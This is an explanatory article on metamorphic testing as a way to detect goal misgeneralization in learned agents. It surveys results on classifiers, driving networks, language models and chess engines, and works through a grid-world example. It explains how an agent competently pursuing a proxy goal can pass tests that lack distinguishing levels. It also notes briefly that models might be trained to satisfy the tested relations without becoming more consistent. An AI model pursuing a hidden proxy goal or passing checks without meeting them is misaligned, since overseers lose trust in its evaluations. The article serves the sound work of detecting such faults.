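# Metamorphic testing for wrong goals in learned agents

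## Testing an agent when the right behaviour is unknown

Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in software when nobody can say whether any single output is correct. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's would be. Engineers first used the method on ordinary programs, such as search routines and numerical software, and later on machine-learning systems. AI safety researchers have described a fault peculiar to systems that learn, in which an agent becomes highly skilled in training but uses that skill to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. The two groups seldom cite each other, but they share a difficulty, because nobody has worked out what an agent ought to do in most of the situations it meets.

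### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The oracle can be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who reads the output. The oracle problem is that often no oracle exists, or the one that does takes too much work to use.

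Finding the shortest route through a road network is a standard example. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of the network (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018, *Metamorphic Testing*), so nobody can list them all to confirm that the program's answer is the shortest. A tester can easily check little more than whether every road on the route exists. A second route-finding program would help only if someone had already established that it was right.

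Testers commonly fall back on a few easy inputs whose answers they know, but the results can be badly misleading. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) describes a faulty program for the sine function that gave the right answers in its first tests, on 0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees, whose sines are well known.

Language models raise a further difficulty because there may be no single correct output to compare with. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that there may be many acceptable ways to answer a question, take a turn in a conversation or plan a course of action.

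### Checking a relation between two runs

Suppose a tester runs a sine program on 57.3 degrees and, in the worked example from the 2004 paper by Chen and colleagues, it returns 0.8415. Without tables the tester cannot say whether that is right. But the sine of any angle x equals the sine of 180° − x, so the tester runs the program again on 122.7 degrees and gets 0.8402. The two numbers ought to be equal and they differ in the third decimal place, so the program has a fault. The tester still does not know the correct value. (It happens to be 0.8415, but nothing in the test depended on that.)

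The rule that the two sines must agree is a metamorphic relation. In its common form, a relation is an implication. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, which presents a tool for testing learned agents, write it in roughly this way:

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

Here P is the program and x and y are two inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation r_in, the outputs must satisfy the relation r_out. For the sine program, r_in is y = 180° − x and r_out is P(x) = P(y). Testers call the original input, 57.3°, the source case and the transformed input, 122.7°, the follow-up case. Writing down a relation takes effort only once. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) stresses that the relation can then check any number of automatically generated pairs.

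The sine example uses a no-change relation, in which the transformation should leave the output unchanged. An expected-change relation specifies how the output should change. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) give the factorial as an example in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. If a program returns r for n!, it should return r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. A program that gives 120 for 5! should give 720 for 6!.

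A relation can be a subset condition instead of an equation. If someone searches a database for records that satisfy A or B or C and then drops C, the new results should be a subset of the old ones. Some relations also don't separate neatly into a part about inputs and a part about outputs. In their 2018 survey, Chen and colleagues take a place c on the route the program returned from a to b, and require that the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b add up to the original distance. The tester cannot construct those follow-up cases until the first run has finished.

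The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), which started from a slightly different problem than the oracle problem. Testers usually set aside a test that a program has passed, since it reveals no error. Chen, Cheung and Yiu thought such tests still held useful information and proposed deriving new ones from them, on the assumption that the program had a fault even though its output looked correct. (The phrase "metamorphic relation" came with later papers.) One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch still to be searched. Their faulty version skips one element too many whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, it correctly returns position 6, but searches for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, both fail and expose the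 fault.

A program that breaks a valid metamorphic relation has a fault, but a program that satisfies the relation may still be faulty. For example, a "sine" program that returned 0.5 for every input would satisfy sin x = sin(180° − x). Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so a valid metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but not sound.

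How much this matters in practice depends on which relations are used. After the faulty sine program had passed on the five familiar angles, Chen and colleagues used the same angles as source cases for ten relations. Each angle exposed the fault through at least two relations, and 90 degrees exposed it through seven. But two of the ten never exposed it, including the basic rule that adding a full turn to an angle leaves its sine unchanged. The 2018 survey by Chen and colleagues cites a more encouraging experiment on six programs, in which an average of three to six sufficiently varied relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. Most experiments of this sort used small or medium-sized programs, or covered only one field of application, and the faults were coding errors, so we can't assume the 90% figure holds for a neural network with the wrong goal.

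### Policies, rewards and levels

The agents in question mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The Pac-Man agent that Tappler and colleagues study gets 10 points for eating a pellet and 500 for completing the game, loses 500 for running into a dangerous ghost, and loses 1 at every step, which encourages speed. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less:

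r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late is worth a little over a third of its face value.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. A level is one layout of the environment, such as a single maze. Designers commonly train on many levels so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

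Even in a simulator, the reward is only part of an oracle. If an agent gets a return of 200 in an unfamiliar level, a tester can't tell from that number whether a better player would have scored 700 or whether 200 was the most the level allowed. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define an agent's regret as its shortfall from the return of the best possible policy. Calculating regret exactly therefore requires knowing the best achievable return, which testers seldom know in a complicated environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also caution that designers may have specified the reward badly for rare situations, which are the ones a tester wants to examine.

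Metamorphic relations can be applied to agents if the tester treats the situation as the input and the behaviour as the output. Gross and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to land a spaceship. If the tester increases the gravity, the agent should use more thrust, and nobody has to calculate the right amount. Tappler and colleagues relate pairs of states and actions. If it is good to move towards a pellet that lies in one direction, the corresponding move should also be good when the whole position is turned round.

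These relations have a less secure basis than those in the 2018 survey's definition, which can be deduced logically from the algorithm the program is supposed to implement. The designers of a landing agent have no such algorithm, so they derive relations from the task and the physics, and can get them wrong. For example, suppose a symmetrical maze has two equally short routes to the exit. An agent may go left in the maze and left again in its mirror image, and play perfectly both times. A relation that required mirrored moves would then produce a false alarm. Chen and colleagues had already allowed for this in 1998 with their route-finder. After swapping the start and destination of a journey on two-way roads, they required the same distance but let the path differ.

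### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function. Their running example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The designers' intended goal is "go to the cheese". "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but very different behaviour in some new situations. As long as the cheese is rarely outside the corner, a mouse that follows the proxy earns nearly all the available reward.

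Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It could still play the game skilfully, but it used that skill to move right instead of to get the coin.

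This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent stops behaving sensibly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the contrast with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and accumulated negative rewards. It would have done better by getting stuck, which would have earned it a reward of roughly zero.

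In the sphere and coin cases, the reward was correct throughout, and the agent rightly scored low on it once the situation changed. A badly written reward is a different problem. Gross and colleagues mention a landing agent that does what it was rewarded for, but hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast.

Researchers draw the boundary between goal misgeneralization and capability failure in slightly different places. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path through a level is under two models. One averages over agents that pursue various possible goals, and the other averages over fixed rules of action that need not serve any goal. On their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are on average more probable under the goal-pursuing model. Shah and colleagues also require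 the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. If the coin agent could not recognise a coin away from the end wall, and could not quickly learn to, its run to the right might still be goal misgeneralization under the first definition but would be a capability failure under the second. Shah and colleagues also state that an agent can have a goal in their sense without any inner representation of it or any desire to reach it. They use the word to describe a pattern in behaviour, and behaviour is all that a metamorphic test observes.

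The moved coin fits the form of an expected-change relation. The source case is a level with the coin at the end, the follow-up case is the same level with the coin elsewhere within reach, and the agent's route should now lead to the new place. The tester doesn't need to know the correct sequence of jumps in either case. Langosco and colleagues presented their work as a study of how agents generalize, and describing it as a metamorphic test is an inference from one literature to the other. The agent broke the relation, but an agent that fell into the first pit or wandered about at random would have broken it too. In software testing, finding a violation is enough, because any fault is worth finding. Here the tester also wants to know what kind of fault it is and what the agent was competently doing instead. The question is whether known changes to a situation can show which goal an agent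 has learned.

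## What metamorphic tests have found in classifiers, driving models and language models

Testers first applied metamorphic relations to learned systems that give one output per input, such as a label, a steering angle or a short answer, and later to agents that act over many steps. Tests of single-output systems have found many thousands of violations, but few of these would help anyone identify what goal a system was pursuing.

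### Classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) sets out relations that many learning programs should satisfy. Hasan (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software*, lists the six changes to input data that Murphy and colleagues considered: shuffling it, reversing its order, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, removing some data and adding more. According to Gao's lecture slides, *Presentation of Three Metaphoric Testing papers*, Murphy and colleagues described the violations they found but gave no counts. One violation led the testers to a bug in MartiRank, a program that learns rules for ranking devices. The program failed when they multiplied all the data by −1.

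In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) tested two classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source package. The k-nearest-neighbours program labels a new case by a vote among the k training examples most similar to it. The naive Bayes program estimates how probable each label is given the case's features, treating the features as independent. Xie and colleagues wrote eleven relations. For example, if the tester swaps the names of the labels throughout the training data, the predicted label should swap too. If the tester adds a feature unrelated to the labels, or deletes every example of a label the program didn't choose, the prediction should stay the same.

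The deletion relation isn't always valid for k-nearest-neighbours. If the winning label had less than half the votes and the tester deletes a rival label, other examples fill the vacant places among the k nearest and may outvote the original winner. Xie and colleagues therefore worked out which relations each algorithm guarantees, and treated violations of the others only as departures from what a user would expect. The k-nearest-neighbours program violated four relations, none of them guaranteed, while the naive Bayes program violated four guaranteed ones. The causes included rounding errors and a formula that gave some probability to labels absent from the training data, so the program sometimes predicted one of them.

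To estimate how many faults their relations would catch, Xie and colleagues also made mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of a program. The relations exposed 19 of 24 k-nearest-neighbours mutants and 20 of 26 naive Bayes mutants. Seven of the eleven undetected mutants behaved exactly like the original program on every test input. As with the sine program, a relation could catch some faults and miss others. Rescaling the data exposed 18 of the naive Bayes mutants but none of the k-nearest-neighbours mutants.

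Many of these faults did little harm to accuracy. On simulated data with clear differences between the classes, the original naive Bayes program mislabelled 0.07% of cases. Five of its mutants had the same error rate, and the relations exposed all five. That is encouraging for detecting agents that perform well for the wrong reasons, but these faults were again coding errors. Each test trained a new classifier on altered data, so it checked the learning program. A learning program with no bugs can still produce an agent with the wrong goal, so testers looking for such agents have to examine the trained network.

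### Driving models

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three trained networks that had done well in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network receives images from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle. They changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, shifted, stretched, slanted and rotated them, and added artificial fog and rain. Despite these changes, each network should steer in roughly the same direction as before.

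"Roughly" needs a number. A car can safely take a range of angles at any moment, so a relation that demanded identical angles would produce a flood of false alarms, and a very loose one would miss real faults. Tian and colleagues settled on this condition:

(θ_human − θ_altered)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ_human is the human-supplied angle for the original image, θ_altered is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and a larger λ allows larger errors. The condition relies on a known answer for the original image, so it isn't a pure metamorphic relation.

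With the tolerance λ set to 5, the three networks produced 6,339 violations. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, of which 4,112 came from one network, Rambo. Rain accounted for 741, but would have accounted for 6,133 with λ at 1 and 63 with λ at 10.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and found that 130 of them, about 2%, were false alarms. They had already tried to remove transformations that change the correct steering angle, such as a rotation of 30 degrees. Their filter kept a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its average error on the originals, so it would also discard any harmless transformation that the network handles badly on average. They didn't apply the filter to fog or rain.

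In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticized the artificial weather images used in earlier tests. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in, and the rain like lines drawn over the scene. If an image resembles nothing a camera would record, a tester can't tell whether the network or the test caused a steering error. Zhang and colleagues instead trained an image generator on ordinary driving footage and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, and used it to redraw sunny scenes in bad weather. They then compared the network's steering angles for the two versions directly, without human labels.

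Zhang and colleagues tested three networks from the Udacity project, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. In snow, with a steering tolerance of 10 degrees, the networks produced 11,635, 4,839 and 334 violations respectively. With a tolerance of 40 degrees, the counts were 10,239, 653 and 14. In rain, Autumn produced 5,279 violations at every tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees, so its steering changed by more than 40 degrees in each of those scenes. Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, which suggests that results on ordinary footage are a poor guide to stability in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their images by eye, so some violations may have come from images that no longer showed the road properly.

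A network that steers 40 degrees differently because of snow has most likely lost track of the road, which in an agent would be called a capability failure. Neither study contains evidence that a network was steering skilfully towards some other goal.

### Language models and false alarms

Text is easy to alter automatically, so testers can generate huge numbers of follow-up cases for language models. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) first searched for relations that other researchers had proposed. The search returned 1,024 papers, and they ended up collecting 191 relations, covering 24 tasks, from 44 papers. Most are no-change relations, in which the tester rewords a text or adds something irrelevant and expects an equivalent answer. The next most common kind requires a different answer, for example after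 the tester adds a "not".

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on Llama 3.1, Hermes 2 and a version of GPT-4. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated how positive a text was, and named the relationship between two people or things in a text. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a text did not establish whether a man was performing, since he could have been playing at home. When given a paraphrase, it answered that the text implied he was performing.

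On average, the models violated the metamorphic relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, Llama 3.1 had 18% and Hermes 2 had 21%. Rates varied more across tasks, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relationships, and most across individual relations, from 0% to 80%. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for current systems.

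Cho and colleagues then checked a sample of 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were true alarms. Their introduction instead gives the sample as 937 and reports a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, although FP normally stands for false positives. The detailed results clearly show that most of the alarms were true. They sampled up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, however often that combination had failed. The 62% is therefore an average over kinds of test, and the share of true alarms among all 99,099 violations could be higher or lower.

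False alarms most often arose because the transformation had changed the meaning too much or too little. For example, one relation introduces a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Failing to answer the second question doesn't show a fault in the model. The sine relation avoids this problem because sin(180° − x) always equals sin x. Cho and colleagues point out that a relation for language, such as "replace the keywords with unrelated terms", is more of a guideline, and a program will sometimes apply it incorrectly. Earlier studies of language software had reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%.

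Other false alarms came from comparing answers. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and it often failed to match "unknown" with other phrasings of the same answer. Some questions also had two correct answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other hasn't made a mistake.

Repeating each test and keeping only the violations that recur removes some random variation in the model's answers, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms from bad transformations. If a transformation scrambles a question, the question is still scrambled on every repeat. Cho and colleagues re-ran every failed test nine more times, and only 28% failed all ten times. False alarms from bad transformations were the most persistent kind. Among the violations checked by hand, 46% of those false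 alarms recurred every time, compared with 21% of the true alarms.

### Judgements that no human can grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a form of metamorphic testing. They chose chess because they wanted a task on which humans are too weak to serve as the oracle. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human plays well enough to grade an engine's judgement of a single position or move.

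Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Fluri and colleagues used four no-change relations:

- Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't affect the score if there are no pawns and no castling, because only those depend on direction.
- Swapping the two sides, so that White gets Black's position and the reverse, gives an equivalent position.
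- If a player has only one legal move, playing it changes nothing about who should win.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move shouldn't change the evaluation much either, because the score already assumes the best play from both sides.

The table gives the share of tested positions in which the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Change | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
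|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move was played, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Stockfish, another engine stronger than any human, also failed some instances of every check.

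Leela examines possible continuations before it scores a position. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also tried a search that repeatedly modified positions to increase the disagreement. With random positions and a stronger setting of the engine, 0.05% of scores differed by more than 0.5, and the guided search raised that to between 0.2% and 0.5%. So a modest set of random source cases may well miss the worst faults in a very capable system.

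Fluri and colleagues applied the same approach to forecasts, where the right answers aren't known yet. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities and checked whether these followed simple rules. For example, the chance that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 1. GPT-4 missed by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of such pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. Rewording a question moved GPT-4's forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. GPT-4's highest violation rate, 58.8%, was for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. That rate isn't comparable with the others, because the check takes the square root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of just over 0.04 exceeds the 0.2 threshold.

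To make GPT-4 more consistent, the researchers told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the adding-up rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations under rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This is a small experiment with one style of prompt, but it suggests that developers could train a model to satisfy the relations they test without making it more consistent elsewhere.

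In a third experiment, testers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to suspects, using real criminal records. The right decision is open to dispute, but a worse record should never help a suspect. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it after the testers had made the record worse. These are blatant errors, but they are weak evidence that the model preferred worse records, because a model with that preference would have shown many more reversals than the 5% the testers found.

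### Why a wrong goal could pass these tests

Most of the violations in these studies are unstable outputs, and an agent with the wrong goal need not be unstable at all.

A chess engine that had learned to finish the game with as many pieces as possible, instead of winning it, would pass all four checks if it estimated its final number of pieces accurately. Rotating the board, swapping the sides or playing the only legal move doesn't change how many pieces a player can keep, and playing the engine's own recommended move wouldn't change an accurate estimate. Its record might even be better than Leela's. Fluri and colleagues didn't test such an engine, but the result follows from the relations, because none of them depends on winning. Similarly, a driving network that had learned to follow the car in front would steer identically in sunshine and in rain, as long as it could detect the car.

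Cho and colleagues have some evidence of how often a stable but wrong answer escapes. Their datasets came with correct answers, so they could compare the two ways of finding faults. In about 27% of tests the model's original answer was wrong and yet the relation held. In about 10% the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. Relations therefore raised an alarm in only about a quarter of the cases where the original answer was wrong, since a model that misunderstood a text often misunderstood the altered version in the same way. In a further 11% the original answer was right and the relation failed, which usually pointed to a problem in the follow-up case that the labels could not have revealed. (All these figures include some false alarms and some correct answers that the automatic comparison marked as wrong.)

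The relation with the 80% failure rate requires the answer to change. It applies when a relationship runs one way, as between a parent and a child. If the tester swaps the two names, the model should give the opposite relationship. Cho and colleagues suspected that their comparison of answers had miscounted some valid responses in this task, though they also list the swap among the relations with few false alarms. A model can violate the relation by giving the same answer both times, which suggests that it gave too little weight to the order of the names. An expected-change relation can therefore give a clue to what a system is responding to, which is closer to what a tester needs to know about an agent's goal.

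## Which transformations can reveal a wrong goal

A metamorphic test can expose a wrong goal only if the wrong goal and the intended one require different behaviour in at least one of the test's two cases. Many common transformations don't meet this condition. If the cheese is always in the corner of a maze, repainting the maze or adding a wall can't show whether an agent is seeking the cheese or the corner.

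### Three kinds of relation

Tests of language software also distinguish between no-change and expected-change relations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) presents a testing method called CheckList that includes both, as invariance tests and directional expectation tests.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, make the same split for robot arms that follow written instructions. An arm told to "pick the apple" should take nearly the same path if the tester writes "grab" instead of "pick", changes the lighting a little, or adds an object well away from the apple. If d is the distance between the two paths, the relation is d ≤ δ for some tolerance δ. When the tester moves the apple, the path should change by a suitable amount:

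α × ‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β × ‖Δp‖

Here ‖Δp‖ is how far the apple moved, and α and β set the smallest and largest acceptable reactions. An arm that keeps reaching for the old spot fails the lower limit. But the condition limits only how much the path changes, so an arm that shifted its path by the right amount in the wrong direction would satisfy it. A tester looking for wrong goals should also check where the arm ends up.

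An ordering relation compares how well the agent does in two situations, whatever it does in them. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, build such relations from changes that make a task easier, such as removing cars from a road. Roughly, situation t relaxes situation s if, for any policy that starts from s, some policy starting from t succeeds at least whenever the first one does. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve there. If the agent fails more often in the easier situation, then

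P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy fails less often than the best one, and the third because t is a relaxation of s. So some policy fails less often from t than π does, and the agent's extra failures there were avoidable.

Each of these relations can reveal or miss a wrong goal, depending on which levels the tester compares.

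### Levels where two goals disagree

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a precise account of when a level separates an intended goal from a proxy. For a level θ, let Best_intended(θ) be the set of policies with the highest expected return under the intended goal, and Best_proxy(θ) the same for the proxy. The level is non-distinguishing if

Best_proxy(θ) ⊆ Best_intended(θ)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if at least one is not. A stricter definition of distinguishing requires a proxy-best policy whose intended return falls short of the best possible by more than some constant C. Every level is one or the other when C is zero, but with a larger C some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy lowers the intended return by no more than C.

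Their full term is "possibly proxy distinguishing". "Possibly" means that only some of the proxy-best policies have to do badly, so the agent under test may be one that doesn't.

In the mouse's maze, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The exceptions are levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy then earns nothing under the intended goal and all policies tie for best.

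If walls cut off the corner but the mouse can still reach the cheese, the level counts as distinguishing, because all policies are optimal under the proxy and some of them avoid the cheese. But the level is nearly useless as a test, since a mouse that wanted only the corner would have no reason to prefer any action and might well eat the cheese.

### Why an agent with the wrong goal can pass

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote these definitions to study training. What follows for metamorphic testing is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Say that a relation is valid if every policy that is best for the intended goal in both the source case and the follow-up case satisfies it. Then:

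1. Suppose both cases are non-distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly is best for the proxy in both cases, so by definition it is also best for the intended goal in both.
2. Every policy that is best for the intended goal in both cases satisfies a valid relation.
3. So the agent passes.

The tester needs at least one distinguishing level to catch an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. Running more pairs without such a level does not help, whether the relation is a no-change, expected-change or ordering relation.

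The argument holds only for valid relations. A corner-seeking mouse might violate a relation that requires mirrored moves in a mirrored maze, even in non-distinguishing levels, but so would some mice that competently pursue the right goal, so the violation is not evidence about goals. The argument also assumes that the agent pursues the proxy flawlessly. Real agents make mistakes and may fail in any level, but a failure in a non-distinguishing level is caused by those mistakes rather than by a wrong goal.

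A test can miss a wrong goal even when both levels are distinguishing. Suppose the cheese lies in a corner other than the mouse's usual one, and the tester only repaints the floor. A corner-seeking mouse goes to its usual corner both times and passes, because the relation compares two runs that are wrong in the same way. Gross and colleagues warn that many relations reveal few faults because they concern trivial properties or accept too wide a range of behaviour.

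Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. If the two goals diverge badly in other situations, a training method that may produce any agent fully capable in the training situations may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in the others.

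Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict give the same answer unless the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. This suggests a metamorphic test, though they don't propose one. The tester takes a correct program, inserts such a bug, and requires the model's verdict to change. Renaming the variables wouldn't distinguish the two goals as long as the engineer could still read the code.

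Abdel Sadek and colleagues also sort edits to a maze by whether they can change its class. Adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point usually preserves the class, unless it affects whether the mouse can reach the cheese. Moving the cheese can change the class. They needed this distinction for training by minimax regret, in which an automated search looks for levels the agent handles badly. When the training levels included no distinguishing ones, a search limited to class-preserving edits couldn't produce any. Likewise, a test suite built only from such edits would contain no distinguishing levels if it started with none.

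### A worked example on a small grid

Take an open grid of five cells by five, with (0,0) at the bottom left and (4,4) at the top right. The agent starts at (0,0), and in training the cheese is always at (4,4). A run ends when the agent reaches the cheese or after 20 moves, and the tester records the end cell. Consider three policies:

- The cheese-seeker takes a shortest open route to the cheese.
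- The corner-seeker takes a shortest open route to (4,4) and stays there.
- The replayer goes right four times and up four times, whatever it sees.

All three reach the cheese in eight moves, so training gives no reason to prefer one to another. The replayer has memorised one sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues note that this is a common result of training without enough variety.

The tester now tries three changes. Repainting the floor shouldn't affect the end cell. Blocking (4,2) shouldn't affect it either, since plenty of eight-move routes to the cheese remain. Moving the cheese to (0,4) should change the end cell to (0,4).

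| Change | Required end cell | Cheese-seeker | Corner-seeker | Replayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the floor | (4,4) | (4,4), pass | (4,4), pass | (4,4), pass |
| Block (4,2) | (4,4) | (4,4), pass | (4,4), pass | (4,1), fail |
| Move the cheese to (0,4) | (0,4) | (0,4), pass | (4,4), fail | (4,4), fail |

The replayer fails the blocked-cell test because it walks along the bottom row, climbs to (4,1) and then pushes against the wall. The corner-seeker is bound to pass that test and the repainting test because both leave the cheese in the corner. Only moving the cheese produces a distinguishing level.

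Moving the cheese also tests an ordering relation. The cheese is now four moves from the start instead of eight, so an agent that can fetch the distant cheese should be able to fetch the nearer one. The corner-seeker breaks this relation too, but that failure shows only that the agent missed the cheese, while the end cell also shows where it went.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

The blocked cell separates the corner-seeker from the replayer, whereas the moved cheese doesn't, since both finish at (4,4). An agent that gets round a new obstacle but ignores the moved cheese seems to be skilfully pursuing something else. An agent that fails both tests has at least a capability failure, so its failure on the moved cheese is weak evidence about any goal. The repainted floor doesn't help because even the replayer passes. A no-change test is useful here only if passing it requires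 some skill.

The blocked-cell test shows that the agent can navigate when the cheese is in the corner, but the agent may be looking for the cheese and become confused when the cheese is somewhere unfamiliar. The tester can check by making both changes at once, with the cheese at (0,4) and a wall at (4,2). The corner-seeker goes round the wall to (4,4), the replayer gets stuck at (4,1), and a confused agent probably ends up somewhere else. Getting round a new obstacle to reach the same wrong place is much better evidence of a wrong goal than missing the cheese.

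Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked whether low reward in distinguishing levels meant that their trained mice were incompetent. They measured how well the mice did in non-distinguishing levels, and scored their behaviour in distinguishing levels by the proxy reward, which they had never used in training. In the two cheese environments, the mice did well in non-distinguishing levels under every training method, and in distinguishing levels the proxy reward was high where the intended reward was low. Friedl and colleagues include both checks in their definition of goal misgeneralization.

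Recording three outcomes instead of two is another way to separate skill from goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two objects. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 mazes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that keeps reaching the wrong object can clearly navigate, but one that usually reaches neither may not be able to.

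They also checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object on three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time. Nothing in training required this consistency, and it is good evidence that the agents were pursuing something.

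An agent with the wrong goal can also pass by luck. There are 70 shortest routes from (0,0) to (4,4), and one goes through (0,4), so a corner-seeker that ignored the cheese could still run into it. If the tester had moved the cheese to the centre of the grid, 36 of the 70 routes would have crossed it, and a corner-seeker choosing among them at random would pass about half the time. A pass rate therefore means little without a baseline for how often such an agent would pass by chance. For their coin game, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

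### Adding a decoy

Relations that require the outcome to stay the same can also expose a proxy, as expected-change and ordering relations can. Suppose the cheese is yellow and an agent has learned to go to the nearest yellow thing. The tester leaves the cheese at (4,4), puts a worthless yellow ball at (0,2), and requires the end cell to stay the same. The cheese-seeker, the corner-seeker and the replayer all pass, but the yellow-seeker stops at the ball and fails.

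The cheese hasn't moved, but the proxy's target has, so the new level distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from "go to the nearest yellow thing", though not from "go to the corner". A level is distinguishing only for a particular pair of goals, so a tester who has one proxy in mind may build a suite that fails to detect another.

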